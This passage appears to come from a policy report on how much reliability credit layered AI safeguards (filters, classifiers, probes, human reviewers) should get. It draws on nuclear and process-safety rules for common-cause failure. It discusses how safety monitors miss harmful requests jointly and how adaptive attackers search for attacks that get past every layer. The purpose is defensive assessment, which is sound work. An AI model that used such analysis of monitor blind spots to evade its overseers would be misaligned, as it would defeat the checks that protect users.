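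An assessor can also give credit for some differences between layers without testing the layers together, by calculating the worst-case bound separately for each kind of attack. Suppose there are two equally common kinds. The reviewer misses 1% of the first and 3% of the second, the probe misses 5% and 1%, and the other layers are weaker than the reviewer on both. The probe is still worse than the reviewer on average, but adding it lowers the bound from 2% to 1%. Against an attacker who uses only the second kind, the bound falls from 3% to 1%.

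### Reasons to add a layer without credit

A developer who would suffer from a harmful incident has a reason besides credit to add a layer, which is protection in case the reviewer is unavailable or performs much worse than in testing. Without the reviewer, the worst-case bound would be 0.05 for the original stack, which is the classifier's miss rate, and 0.03 with the probe added. An assessor could report the bound without the reviewer alongside the bound for the full stack, which would give the developer some recognition for backing up the strongest layer.

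Sometimes the developer should leave a layer out, because extra layers cost money and refuse harmless requests, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer stack. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and the probe wrongly refuses 0.5% of the harmless ones, or about 5,000 a day. If the first three layers fail independently, they let through one harmful request every 100 days, so the probe causes about half a million false refusals for each harmful request it stops. If the three layers overlap completely and the probe catches half of what they miss, it stops one harmful request a day and causes about 5,000 false refusals for each one.

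The probe is probably not worth adding in the first case, but it may be in the second. Neither rule is a good guide to that decision, because assuming independence credits the probe with a 97% improvement in the first case, where it does little, and the worst-case rule gives it no credit in the second.

### The cost of joint evidence

Defenders of the worst case can reply that developers have a reason to produce evidence if it can override the default. This works only if developers can run enough tests. The number of failure-free tests needed to support a claimed failure rate with 95% confidence is about three divided by that rate. Assuming independence gives the four-layer stack a rate of 0.000003, which would take about a million tests to support. Each further tenfold reduction requires ten times as many tests and lowers the rate by a tenth as much as the previous one.

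If the first three layers together catch all 2,995 cases needed to claim a joint miss rate of 0.001, running the probe on the same cases cannot show any improvement, because no misses remain for it to catch. The developer would need a test large enough for the three layers to miss something. Once joint misses become rare, added layers again earn no credit, although the stack's credited rate is now 0.001 instead of 0.02.

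Testing the layers in sequence saves money, especially if the automatic layers go first. Of 10,000 harmful cases, the human reviewer would then see at most 500, because the classifier misses only 5%. The tester should mix in harmless cases so the reviewer does not learn to reject everything.

Tests against adaptive attackers take more work, since each attempt is a search for a working attack. Even a developer whose stack stopped all 300 of Alotaibi and Ahmed's attempts could claim a failure rate of only about 0.01 against those attacks. The reply is therefore convincing for a developer who needs to get from 0.02 to 0.005 on ordinary harmful cases. It is much weaker for claims of 0.0001, or for any claim about a determined attacker that depends on a long run of tests without a failure.

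### Digital upgrades at US nuclear plants

US nuclear plants provide evidence on whether strict assumptions about shared failure change behaviour. Since 1993, NRC policy has assumed that a software fault could disable redundant digital channels together, and has generally required a different backup for any safety function that could be lost this way. The industry argues that the policy deterred plant owners from replacing ageing analog controls with safer digital ones.

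Campbell (2022), in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, made this case to the NRC for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. He argued that diverse backups added cost and complexity and slowed the adoption of equipment that can test itself. He cited one utility where, after digital upgrades, the rate of emergency shutdowns associated with feedwater controls fell by 95% at boiling-water reactors. The rate associated with turbine controls fell by 83% at boiling-water reactors and 74% at pressurised-water reactors. But these were non-safety systems, which owners could upgrade with limited regulatory approval. The figures show a benefit from upgrades that went ahead, and a digital protection system might not bring a similar benefit.

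NRC staff accepted part of the industry's complaint. Their draft *Agency-wide Digital Instrumentation and Controls Action Plan to Improve Regulatory Processes* (2016) reported that some companies hesitated to seek licences unless regulatory uncertainty fell. It described the treatment of common-cause software failure as "problematic for licensees". The staff also thought that keeping obsolete equipment might reduce safety. Industry data for 2013 showed a rising rate of emergency shutdowns due to failures of safety-system equipment, but not how many of these failures digital replacements would have prevented.

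In *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory, Thomas and Scarola (2018) wrote that digital common-cause failure was the reason some operators had deferred upgrades and kept maintaining their old systems at high cost.

Judging by these documents, the policy probably delayed some upgrades, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades* blames both the NRC's rules and the small number of reactors built in the United States since the 1970s. The NRC took five years to review digital protection systems for the Oconee plant in South Carolina, according to Reuters Events' *US operator urges faster changes to I&C rules holding back digitization*, which cites the institute. Hunton, England and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Related Instrumentation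 and Control Pilot Upgrade*, found that owners remained reluctant even after reforms had largely removed the regulatory barriers, because they saw regulatory and financial risks in going first. Slow and unpredictable reviews may have deterred owners as much as the assumption about shared failure did.

The contrast with non-safety systems is the best evidence that some kind of regulation slowed digital upgrades to safety systems. By 2018, the industry had spent 20 years installing digital controls in non-safety systems at most US plants, while many safety systems remained analog. But safety systems must meet many other requirements, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of the common-cause policy.

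In January 2026, the NRC approved a digital upgrade at Constellation's Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. Constellation (2026) put the price at $167 million. According to NRC (2026), Limerick is the first operating plant with permission to replace multiple analog safety systems with a single digital one. *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) describes a project that includes a separate, diverse protection system as a backup, so the cost of this backup did not rule out the upgrade.

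A rule about shared failure can also affect which protections engineers choose. *Protecting Against Digital Common-Cause Failure* (2010), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry body, argues that the usual focus on diversity overlooks defensive design, which prevents the conditions that would trigger a software fault, typically without making the system more complex. Diversity also gives little protection if engineers build both systems to the same mistaken requirements. Similarly, a safeguard developer who can earn credit only for a better reviewer could neglect cheaper ways to prevent joint misses.

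The nuclear case does not directly test worst-case credit, because the NRC's policy pushed owners to add a different layer, whereas worst-case credit does not reward a developer for adding a weaker one. The evidence suggests that strict treatment of shared failure can delay improvements to a main system, but it does not show that owners installed fewer backups.

It also casts doubt on the idea that a strict default will produce the evidence needed to replace it. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, a paper to the NRC's commissioners, Dorman (2022) wrote that the policy had worked successfully. But after 29 years, the staff still considered experience insufficient to quantify how often digital common-cause failures occur. A rule that slows the installation of digital systems also slows how quickly operating experience with them builds up. AI developers are better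 placed to gather evidence because they can run joint tests before deployment.

### Nichols and Zeckhauser's objection

A broader objection is that cautious estimates can make people less safe by directing money to the wrong risks. Nichols and Zeckhauser made this argument about US regulation of cancer-causing chemicals in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986).

Cautious assumptions compound. If a risk estimate is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles each one, the result is 32 times the expected risk. In comments on digital systems reproduced in NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, objected to combining a common-cause failure probability of 1 with already cautious assumptions about fires. NRC staff refused to accept best estimates because data were lacking, but said reviewers could accept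 justified conservative values below 1.

Overstatement does more damage because it inflates some risks more than others. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagined a substance A that is twice as dangerous as substance B. If the assessor overstates A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B appears two and a half times as dangerous as A. A regulator who acts on these figures will control B more strictly, even though A is more dangerous.

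In another example, a person must choose between two chemicals. Chemical A carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 per year. Chemical B is probably harmless but has a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000, so its expected risk is 1 in 20,000. Someone who compares worst cases will choose A and double their chance of getting cancer. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that risk aversion does not justify this choice, because the possible outcomes with either chemical are the same, cancer or no cancer, so only the probability of cancer matters.

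Worst-case credit can cause the same mistake. Suppose a developer can deploy either the three-layer stack, with a worst-case bound of 0.02, or a single safeguard with a well-measured miss rate of 0.01, but not both. The single safeguard ranks higher on worst-case credit. But with an average weight of 0.1 on the worst case, the stack's expected joint miss rate is only 0.0021, about a fifth of the single safeguard's. The stack is the worse choice only if the average weight exceeds about 0.5.

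Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to attach probabilities to the competing estimates, and regulators to base decisions on the expected value. They admitted that for several steps in cancer risk assessment nobody could judge those probabilities objectively, which left only expert opinion. They also called it an open question whether cautious estimates increase or reduce overall risk. Caution did not lead to a bad decision in their main case, the 1985 decision to cut lead in petrol. Critics feared that the cut would increase benzene, whose risk the Environmental Protection Agency had estimated much more cautiously than lead's. The agency went ahead anyway, partly because even the inflated benzene risk was small by comparison.

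Some risk assessors reject the premise that official estimates are too high. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration disputed the view in Congress that risk experts are overcautious. Nobody has compared enough worst-case bounds for safeguards with joint test results to know how much the bounds typically overstate the risk.

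The best answer to Nichols and Zeckhauser is to use different figures for different decisions. A developer deciding how to spend a safety budget should compare expected joint miss rates, because a worst-case ranking may favour the less effective option. A regulator deciding what the developer may claim can still use the worst-case bound as a limit. If that limit would lead the developer to choose the single safeguard over the stack, about 300 joint test cases without a miss would be enough to credit the stack with a miss rate below 0.01.

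This answer requires a regulator who will accept such a test. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that the US Food and Drug Administration weighs the harm from drugs it approves too heavily relative to the harm from withholding useful ones, partly to avoid blame. A regulator of AI safeguards could have the same bias, because people would blame it for crediting a stack that later failed but would seldom notice the attacks that a discouraged layer would have stopped.

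## What nuclear regulators accept

Nuclear regulators have long had to decide how much credit to give redundant protection systems that almost never fail together. For some decisions, British and US regulators assume that redundant equipment fails together and ask whether the plant would cope. For others, they cap the reliability that an operator may claim, or accept an estimate of dependence based on failure records.

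The usual measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protection system fails to act when needed. It corresponds to an AI safeguard's miss rate.

### Britain's cap on reliability claims

Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, judge each operator's safety case against published principles. Under Principle EDR.3 of ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), operators should explicitly address common-cause failure wherever they rely on redundant or diverse equipment for high reliability. In the explanatory paragraphs, ONR adds that operators should generally claim no better than one failure per 100,000 demands. ONR describes this limit as its judgement of the best figure that current data and methods could support for a simple system. For a complex or novel system, the limit may have to be one in 10,000 or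 one in 1,000.

Suppose a shutdown system has four channels, any one of which can stop the reactor, and each channel fails on one demand in 100. If the failures are independent, all four channels fail together on one demand in 100 million. The cap raises that to one in 100,000, a thousand times higher. The worst-case bound is one in 100, a thousand times higher again.

The cap does not excuse the operator from estimating dependence. If the evidence supported a beta factor of 10%, the system's failure probability would be about one in 1,000, and the operator could claim no more than that. The cap matters only when the calculation gives a lower probability than ONR thinks anyone can justify. (Many US risk studies set a similar floor under the probability that operators fail at several tasks in a row.)

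ONR will consider a figure better than the cap in exceptional circumstances, if data accumulate and methods improve. Otherwise, an operator who needs a better figure has to provide at least two independent safety measures. ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for inspectors, puts the usual cap for a single system between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, whatever redundancy or diversity the system contains. For faults expected more than once in a thousand years, the guide generally calls for at least two diverse systems.

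Under the guide, operators should also look for shared causes outside the plant. Where reasonably practicable, they should show that safety equipment and its parts do not come from the same sub-supplier. This can be difficult with global supply chains, and the guide advises operators to define their diversity requirements before they approach suppliers.

### Stricter limits for software

ONR gives computer-based systems less credit. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) starts from a failure probability of about 0.3, which is almost no credit. An operator can claim a lower figure by showing that the developers followed good practice at every stage and that an independent team has examined the finished system. The lowest failure rate an operator can claim for any single computer-based system is one failure in 10,000 demands. For systems in less important safety classes, the limit is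 one in 1,000 or one in 100, even when they meet all the criteria for their class.

The same guide covers a case much like a stack of weak safeguards. Plants have many control systems that are used in routine operation and also help prevent accidents. An operator could claim a little risk reduction from each and multiply the results. ONR warns inspectors that this can produce far too much credit, because it is hard to tell whether the software in several systems would fail together. In any one accident sequence, the operator should claim a combined failure probability no lower than about 0.1 for these systems. If the operator wants more credit, the inspector considers whether each system should meet the full requirements for a safety system.

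For three such systems that each fail on one demand in ten, the limit equals the worst-case bound of 0.1, whereas multiplying their failure rates would give 0.001. But if each system failed on three demands in ten, the worst-case bound would be 0.3, and the 0.1 limit would allow more credit than the bound.

### Multiplying across two systems

British regulators have accepted multiplying the failure probabilities of systems that differ enough. At Sizewell B, the plant whose two protection systems prompted Littlewood and Rushby's work, the two systems together needed a failure probability of one in 10 million. The operator reached that figure by multiplying one in 1,000 for the computer-based primary system by one in 10,000 for the secondary system. According to ONR, the justification relied on the secondary system being simple and hardware-based. Assuming worst-case dependence would have supported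 a claim of only one in 10,000 for the pair.

ONR does not automatically extend this treatment to two complex computer-based systems. It says it "remains an open question despite significant research" whether such systems can be shown to be independent enough to multiply their claimed failure probabilities. When a safety function needs to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, ONR therefore expects a simple hardware-based backup.

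Two diverse computer-based systems may still be acceptable as a special case. The operator must examine the relevant science and past precedents, obtain an independent assessment of everything that could make both systems fail, and keep the case under review. ONR gives no formula for turning this evidence into a number. An operator can therefore make a successful safety case without a measured joint failure rate, but must persuade an initially doubtful inspector.

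### The 2026 British draft

ONR has since published a shorter set of principles for consultation, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)*. Its principle on common-cause failure, EDS.5, keeps the reasoning behind the cap but contains no number. The possibility of common-cause failure, rather than the number of redundant trains (sets of equipment that can each do the whole job), limits how reliable the system can be. A claim of high reliability is credible only if the operator has taken measures such as diversity and physical separation. If these are not enough, the operator should add independent safety measures, as under the 2014 principles.

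The numerical caps remain in the two 2023 guides, but the guide on computer-based systems partly supports its limit of one in 10,000 by citing the 2014 paragraph that contains the figure of one in 100,000. If ONR adopts EDS.5 as drafted, the caps will rest on guidance for inspectors and no longer on the common-cause principle. ONR scheduled its next major review of the computer guide for December 2026 and of the redundancy guide for October 2028.

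Under the draft, if a common-cause failure makes a safety system act when it should not, the operator's analysis should assume that the same failure also disables every other safety function the system provides. The operator may assume that losing those functions does not make the original fault worse.

### US digital policy since 1993

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took a different approach to digital protection systems. Redundant channels often run identical software, so one undetected design error could disable them all. In 1993, the commissioners told applicants to assume such failures and analyse each one alongside every event in the plant's accident analysis. If a failure could disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide a diverse means of performing either that function or another that would protect the plant.

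The policy required applicants to assume that the shared software failure happened, rather than estimate its probability, but it was less strict about the rest of the analysis. The commissioners regarded these failures as too unlikely to include among the events that a plant must be designed to withstand. Applicants could therefore use "best-estimate" methods, meaning realistic values for conditions such as power, temperature and pressure at the start of the event. The backup could also be equipment without full safety-grade qualification, if it was good enough for the job.

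A fourth part of the policy called for independent displays and controls in the main control room so that operators could start critical safety functions by hand. The commissioners found the staff's wording of this part "highly prescriptive and detailed", according to NRC, and approved the details only as general guidance to apply case by case.

By 2022, the staff wanted more flexibility. Dorman proposed letting applicants argue that a postulated failure posed little risk, or that measures other than diversity dealt with it adequately. He did not propose letting them estimate how likely the failure was. Existing risk models left out many hardware and software details and could not be used to compare how much different design techniques reduced risk. The staff therefore said that, for the most important systems, they could not approve a numerical argument that good design had made the failure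 less likely. They had more confidence in a bounding calculation, which deliberately assumes a high probability of failure.

The commissioners approved the proposal in May 2023 with edits, which NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* sets out. An applicant must now show that each postulated failure "can be reasonably prevented or mitigated or is not risk significant". Any measure other than diversity needs stronger justification the more the failure would add to risk. If the failure is risk-significant and the applicant does not show that those measures are adequate, it must still provide a diverse means.

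The commissioners allowed more flexibility on the control-room requirement than their staff did. Dorman had called it impractical to base that requirement on risk, because operators would need the separate controls if the digital system failed. The final policy lets an applicant propose an alternative if the plant's design is equally safe.

### A review under Branch Technical Position 7-19

The ninth revision of NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (May 2024) guides NRC reviewers in applying the policy and incorporates the 2023 changes. For example, a plant might want to replace its analog reactor trip system, which shuts down the reactor in an emergency, with a digital one that has four redundant divisions running the same software.

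The reviewer first checks how important the system is. A reactor trip system belongs in the highest category, so the applicant must submit a detailed assessment of shared failures. For a minor system with no connection to a more important one, the applicant can skip this assessment by showing that the system's failure would not affect a safety function or put the plant in a condition that staff could not reasonably manage.

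Next, the applicant may try to rule out a shared failure:

- **Diversity inside the system** counts if each diverse portion can perform the safety function alone. The portions must not share vulnerable resources such as power supplies or memory, or engineering tools whose failure could affect them all. Four divisions with identical software do not qualify.
- **Testing** counts only if it covers every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. This is feasible only for very simple designs.
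- **Another technical measure** may count if the applicant explains which causes it addresses and shows that it works. One example is a timer, independent of the system's software, that puts equipment into a safe state.

For less important systems, but not for a reactor trip system, the applicant could also rely on a qualitative case based on design features, the quality of the development process and operating experience.

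If the applicant cannot rule out the failure, it analyzes each event in the safety report separately, assuming that the digital system fails to trip the reactor. The plant may still pass without a new backup if the consequences stay within limits. For events expected during a plant's life, the radiation release must not cause more than 10% of the guideline dose, and the reactor's coolant boundary must hold. For rarer accidents, the release may cause up to the full guideline dose, but the containment must also remain intact.

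More likely, the applicant will need to credit something outside the digital system. Many plants already have separate equipment for when the normal trip system fails. The reviewer can accept this equipment if it responds to the same events and is not vulnerable to the same failure. A manual shutdown can also count if operators have enough time and their controls connect downstream of the digital equipment. The third option is to add a new diverse system.

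The reviewer may then assume that the diverse equipment works as designed. The analysis gives the redundant digital channels no credit, but it is much more lenient than it first appears because it does not account for how often the diverse equipment would fail by itself.

The reviewer also considers false actions, such as the digital system starting emergency equipment when nothing is wrong. These can be harder to handle than a complete failure to act. If one division starts emergency cooling and the displays wrongly show that the whole system has started, operators may take longer to notice the problem. The analysis treats a false action as the start of an event and does not combine it with another accident.

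### Putting the probability at one

Since 2023, the applicant has also been able to argue from risk. In the simplest version, the applicant calculates the plant's risk with the probability of the shared failure set to 1 and compares it with the risk if the failure never happens. The failure is not risk-significant if it adds less than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage and less than one in ten million per year to the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material. Ordinary design and checking processes are then enough to address it, provided the application also meets the NRC's general principles for using risk estimates, such as keeping adequate safety margins.

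Suppose the plant needs its digital system to trip the reactor once a year, the backup fails on one demand in 1,000, and core damage follows whenever both fail. With the digital system's failure probability set to 1, the added core damage frequency is 1 × 1 × 0.001, or one in 1,000 per year, which is a thousand times the threshold. A different digital system might be needed only once in 1,000 years and have a backup that fails on one demand in 2,000. Its added frequency is 0.001 × 1 × 0.0005, or one in two million per year, which is below the threshold.

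The second system passes because the plant rarely needs it and has a good backup. The quality of the digital system's software does not affect the calculation. An applicant may instead use a conservative probability below 1, but must give a technical basis showing that the plant still has adequate defence in depth.

The NRC is similarly cautious about diversity scores. One of its reports describes a way to calculate how diverse a system is, but reviewers should not accept the result as the only justification, because nobody has benchmarked the method.

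### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has proposed broader changes since the ninth revision. In December 2025, NRC (2025) proposed adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, an engineering standard for reactor safety systems, into its regulations. NRC's *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2026) followed in March 2026 as two draft volumes. On 1 July, NRC (2026) announced a proposed overhaul of reactor licensing that would make more use of risk estimates and flexible requirements. A proposed rule does not by itself change the policy on shared digital failures, but the NRC is moving towards letting applicants rely more on risk estimates.

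### Realistic estimates in risk assessment

Both countries treat dependence differently when estimating the risk of the whole plant. Probabilistic risk assessment combines the frequency of events that could start an accident with the failure probabilities of the equipment meant to stop it. Cautious assumptions about every component would compound, and in its 1995 policy statement on the method, which Dorman cites, the NRC asked for assessments to be "as realistic as practicable". For pumps, valves and other familiar hardware, US analysts estimate dependence from failure records, using parameters such as alpha factors.

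In Britain, one safety case can use two failure probabilities for the same computer-based system. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the figure that justifies the system's design to have 95% to 99% statistical confidence. The figure in the risk assessment can be a best estimate with 50% confidence, and in some circumstances it can be below the usual limit of one in 10,000.

To support a failure probability of one in 10,000, an operator needs about 46,000 tests without a failure at 99% confidence, but only about 7,000 at 50%. By the same arithmetic, a claim of one in 100,000 at 99% confidence would take about 460,000 such tests, which helps to explain why ONR doubts that operators can support such claims for software. The tests must also resemble real demands, occur in realistic proportions and start with the system in the same state.

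US regulators would like similar estimates for digital equipment but do not have the data. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) found 43 digital failures among 1,580 formal US event reports from 2016 to 2023, and 636 possible digital failures in a broader US industry database covering 1997 to 2023. In the broader database, the cause was unknown for 89% of the events involving hardware and 61% of those involving software. The records also did not consistently show how many devices were in use, how long they had run or how often the plant had needed them, so the failure counts cannot be converted into failure probabilities.

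Liu and colleagues also distinguish two situations that a single common-cause factor would treat as one. In the first, redundant processors fail together because they run the same faulty software, which is a common-cause failure in the usual sense. In the second, one digital failure disables several different plant functions or misleads the operators, and analysts should usually represent that link directly in the risk model. For dependencies like these, Liu and colleagues think explicit modelling, stand-in events or bounding cases may work better than the factors developed for hardware.

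AI developers could run into the same data problem. A log of harmful answers that got past every safeguard gives a joint miss rate only if the developer also knows how many harmful requests the stack received.

### Comparison with the worst-case bound

None of these rules generally equals the worst-case bound. The table shows what each approach would give for the filter, classifier and reviewer, whose miss rates are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The cap of 0.001 is only an illustration, since no nuclear figure applies to AI safeguards.

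| Approach | Assumption | Credited joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | The layers fail independently | 0.0001 |
| Cap | No stack may claim better than 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Estimated dependence | The beta factor is 10% | 0.0021 |
| Worst-case bound | The misses overlap as much as possible | 0.02 |
| Postulated failure of filter and classifier | Only the reviewer works, at its own miss rate | 0.02 |
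| Postulated failure of classifier and reviewer | Only the filter works, at its own miss rate | 0.10 |
| Postulated failure of all three | Nothing in the stack works | 1 |

The postulated failure gives the same result as the worst-case bound only if the strongest layer survives. It is stricter if the strongest layer shares a design with another layer that fails. For example, if the reviewer sees only summaries written by the model behind the classifier, one flaw in that model could defeat both the classifier and the reviewer. An NRC-style analysis would then credit only the filter, while the worst-case bound would still credit the reviewer's miss rate of 0.02. But if the assessor also assumed that the surviving layer works as designed, as NRC reviewers may for diverse equipment, the credited joint miss rate would fall to zero, which is far too low for a filter that misses one harmful case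 in ten.

The NRC's approach also requires the assessor to decide which layers could share a flaw, whereas the worst-case bound needs only their miss rates. The US policy therefore allows credit for diversity even without a joint test, as happened in Britain for Sizewell B. In both countries the applicant has to show why the diverse equipment would not fail from the same cause.

The nuclear rules are a weaker precedent for attacks. In Branch Technical Position 7-19, "common-cause failure" always means a failure caused by a hidden design defect, and reviewers check cybersecurity features only to make sure they do not interfere with safety functions. ONR likewise covers cyberattacks in a separate part of its guidance on computer-based systems. That part includes precautions such as access controls but gives no numerical credit for stopping an attacker.

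## What process-safety regulators and standards accept

Operators of chemical plants and fuel depots often assess their safeguards by multiplying the layers' failure probabilities, which assumes that the layers fail independently. The analyst must first show that each layer is independent of the others, and a layer not shown to be independent usually gets no separate credit.

### Layer of protection analysis

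The method is called layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. The analyst starts with an initiating event, such as an operator opening the wrong valve, and estimates how often it happens. The rest is multiplication:

accident frequency = initiating-event frequency × probability of each necessary condition × failure probability of each qualifying layer.

The analyst does this for every initiating event, adds up the results and compares the total with a target. If the total exceeds the target, the analyst uses the gap to work out how reliable an extra layer must be.

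In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the environmental agencies jointly regulate major fuel depots. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which industry and trade unions helped to write, explains how to apply the method to tanks that might overflow. In one example, a weekly task with a 1% chance of human error each time gives 0.52 errors a year. Suppose the task is choosing which tank receives a delivery of petrol. The other figures in the table are hypothetical.

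| Step | Probability | Frequency per year so far |
|---|---|---|
| Operator sends petrol to the wrong tank | 0.01 in each of 52 weeks | 0.52 |
| That tank has too little room | 0.1 | 0.052 |
| High-level alarm and operator response fail | 0.1 | 0.0052 |
| Automatic shutdown fails | 0.01 | 0.000052 |
| Air is still enough for a large vapour cloud to form | 0.1 | 0.0000052 |
| The cloud explodes | 0.5 | 0.0000026 |
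| People are close enough to be killed | 0.3 | 0.00000078 |

HSE treats a frequency below one in a million per year as broadly acceptable for an accident that kills two to ten people. This scenario meets that target, provided other ways of overfilling the tank do not push the total frequency above it.

Now suppose the operator who chose the wrong tank must also respond to the alarm. In the simplest version of the method, the analyst assumes this person will get the response wrong too. The analyst therefore gives the alarm no credit, and the frequency rises tenfold to 7.8 in a million, almost eight times the target.

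### The qualifying tests

Under the HSE guidance, a protection layer has to pass three tests:

- **Effective.** The layer can prevent the accident by itself. It must detect the problem, determine what to do and act in time. A level sensor with an alarm is not a layer unless someone will respond and has a way to stop the flow.
- **Independent.** The layer does not depend on any other layer or on whatever caused the initiating event.
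- **Auditable.** The operator can check that the layer still works, for example through regular tests.

The process industry's international standard for safety systems, IEC 61511, has a similar list. Under the standard, as quoted in *A discussion of some common pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011), a layer is independent if the analyst can demonstrate that it has no potential for common-cause failure with any other claimed layer.

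In a simple analysis, the analyst counts two layers as one if they share a sensor, an operator or a valve. If the analyst keeps the more reliable layer, the pair's credit equals the worst-case bound. The rule is stricter when a layer shares a part with the initiating event. If a tank overfills because its gauge has stuck, an alarm that relies on the same gauge has already failed and gets no credit.

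A more detailed analysis can accept "sufficient" independence instead. IEC 61511 requires the likelihood of shared failures to be low enough compared with the reliability required of the layers. The assessment can be qualitative, but it must cover diversity and physical separation as well as shared parts. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, gives the example of two flow sensors with separate connections to the same pipe. The sensors share no parts, but the same fluid could plug both connections.

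### Limits on the ordinary control system

The hardest cases involve the control system that runs the plant day to day. It usually does not meet the strict requirements for a safety system, but companies want to count its alarms and automatic corrections as protection layers.

Ed Marszal, the head of Kenexis and a member of the ISA 84 committee, which helps develop the standard, read out the relevant clauses in a 2025 podcast. Clause 9.3.2 limits each layer in the ordinary control system to a risk reduction of 10, so the analyst can't assume a failure probability below 0.1. Clause 9.3.4 lets the analyst credit at most one such layer if a control system failure starts the accident, and at most two if something else does. The HSE guidance, which refers to the 2004 edition, gives the same limits.

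Marszal illustrates the rule with an industrial heater whose tubes can burst if liquid stops flowing through them. The control system regulates the flow, sounds an alarm if the tubes get too hot and turns down the burner if the flow drops. The analyst may credit both the alarm and the burner control if a pump fails, but only one of them if the flow controller fails. That would probably be the alarm, because the burner control typically uses the same flow sensor as the failed controller.

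Clause 9.3.5 allows these credits only if each layer is separate enough from the initiating cause and from the other layer to achieve the risk reduction claimed for it. Marszal recommends separate sensors, input cards, output cards and output devices, so that the layers share only a central processor. A standby controller does not count as independent of the main one, because the two share parts and the standby takes over only if the system detects the main controller's failure.

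HSE adds that the operator should restrict who can change the control program, provide backup power and keep written instructions for when a screen freezes. A company that cannot support a detailed analysis of the shared parts should claim only one function, and some companies never claim more.

According to Marszal, fault-tree calculations show that two layers sharing only a processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but not 1,000. If the processor fails on one demand in 500, for example, the layers running on it will all fail together at least that often, no matter how many there are.

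The standard also limits the reliability an analyst can claim for an ordinary control system when its failure is the initiating event. The analyst must assume at least 0.0876 dangerous failures a year, or about one every eleven years, even if the plant's records suggest a lower rate. As with Britain's nuclear caps, good test results alone cannot remove this limit. To claim a lower rate, the company has to design and operate the whole system to the standard.

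### What HSE found after Buncefield

In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in England for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded. Two level instruments on the tank had failed, and neither the alarm nor the overfill protection worked. Companies with similar depots then submitted analyses of their own tanks to HSE, which asked its laboratory to review a sample of the analyses.

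Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, looked at 15 analyses, seven of them in detail. They found that many failed to show that the layers were independent. At least five of the seven had this problem:

- At companies B and C, two layers relied on the same programmable controller.
- At companies D and E, the same operator had to respond to both alarms.
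- Company G claimed credit for an alarm from its tank-gauging system, although a failure of that system was one of its initiating events.

These errors can be large. Company E gave its two alarm layers failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.085, which multiply to 0.0085. Chambers and colleagues thought that one layer should be discounted because both relied on the same operator, and that neither should be credited with a failure probability below 0.1. The pair's failure probability should therefore have been at least 0.1, about twelve times the company's figure.

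Analysts also assumed independence when they estimated how often initiating events occur. For a ship arriving with more ethanol than its documents showed, Company A multiplied 14 deliveries a year by the probabilities of an excess (0.001), of an outside checker missing it (0.001) and of the tank operator missing it (0.1). The result was 1.4 events per million years.

Company A's initiating events for ethanol added up to about one every 4,300 years, whereas company B's added up to almost 12 a year. Company B had more deliveries, 192 a year, but that cannot explain a 50,000-fold difference. Chambers and colleagues thought company A's frequencies were too low and company B's might be too high. Company A had concluded that its existing protection was sufficient.

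The reviewers knew the sites only from what the companies had submitted, so they may have misunderstood some systems. The errors in the analyses did not always lead to weak protection. Eleven of the 15 analyses recommended adding or upgrading to an overfill system that met IEC 61511. Three, including company A's, concluded that the existing systems met the risk target.

### The guidance and the second review

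The HSE guidance followed in December 2009. It gave detailed advice on independence but also set a minimum that did not depend on the analysis. Every large petrol tank should have an overfill-prevention system that meets at least the standard's lowest safety integrity level, which means reducing risk by a factor of at least 10. The system should preferably be automatic, and physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. A company may use other measures if it shows that a separate automatic system would create more serious risks elsewhere.

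Regulators then asked the 50 British sites with such tanks for analyses. Chambers and Pearson reported that the supporting evidence had improved in some of the analyses, but mistakes about independence persisted. Some companies still claimed credit for a control-system layer when the initiating event was a failure of that same system.

In another analysis, one operator read the tank gauge and a second checked the reading by dipping the tank. The analyst assigned each an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one in a million. Chambers and Pearson objected that people who work together do not make mistakes independently, and that 0.001 was optimistic and unjustified.

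In its guidance, HSE tells analysts to ask why a checker would notice an error that the first person missed. Suppose an operator has to open a valve and a colleague has to confirm that it is open. If the operator forgets the task, the colleague may never be asked to check. If the operator opens the wrong valve and directs the colleague to it, the colleague will confirm that the wrong valve is open. The operator may also take less care because someone else will check. HSE gives no standard figure for the benefit of a second check and advises analysts to claim no benefit when in doubt.

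The same reasoning applies to human review of an AI system. A reviewer who sees only the requests that a classifier flags cannot catch anything the classifier misses. The classifier detects the problem and the reviewer decides what to do, so together they make up one layer.

### When analysts need a fault tree

A simple LOPA credits a layer either in full or not at all. A fault tree can give partial credit because it represents shared parts separately.

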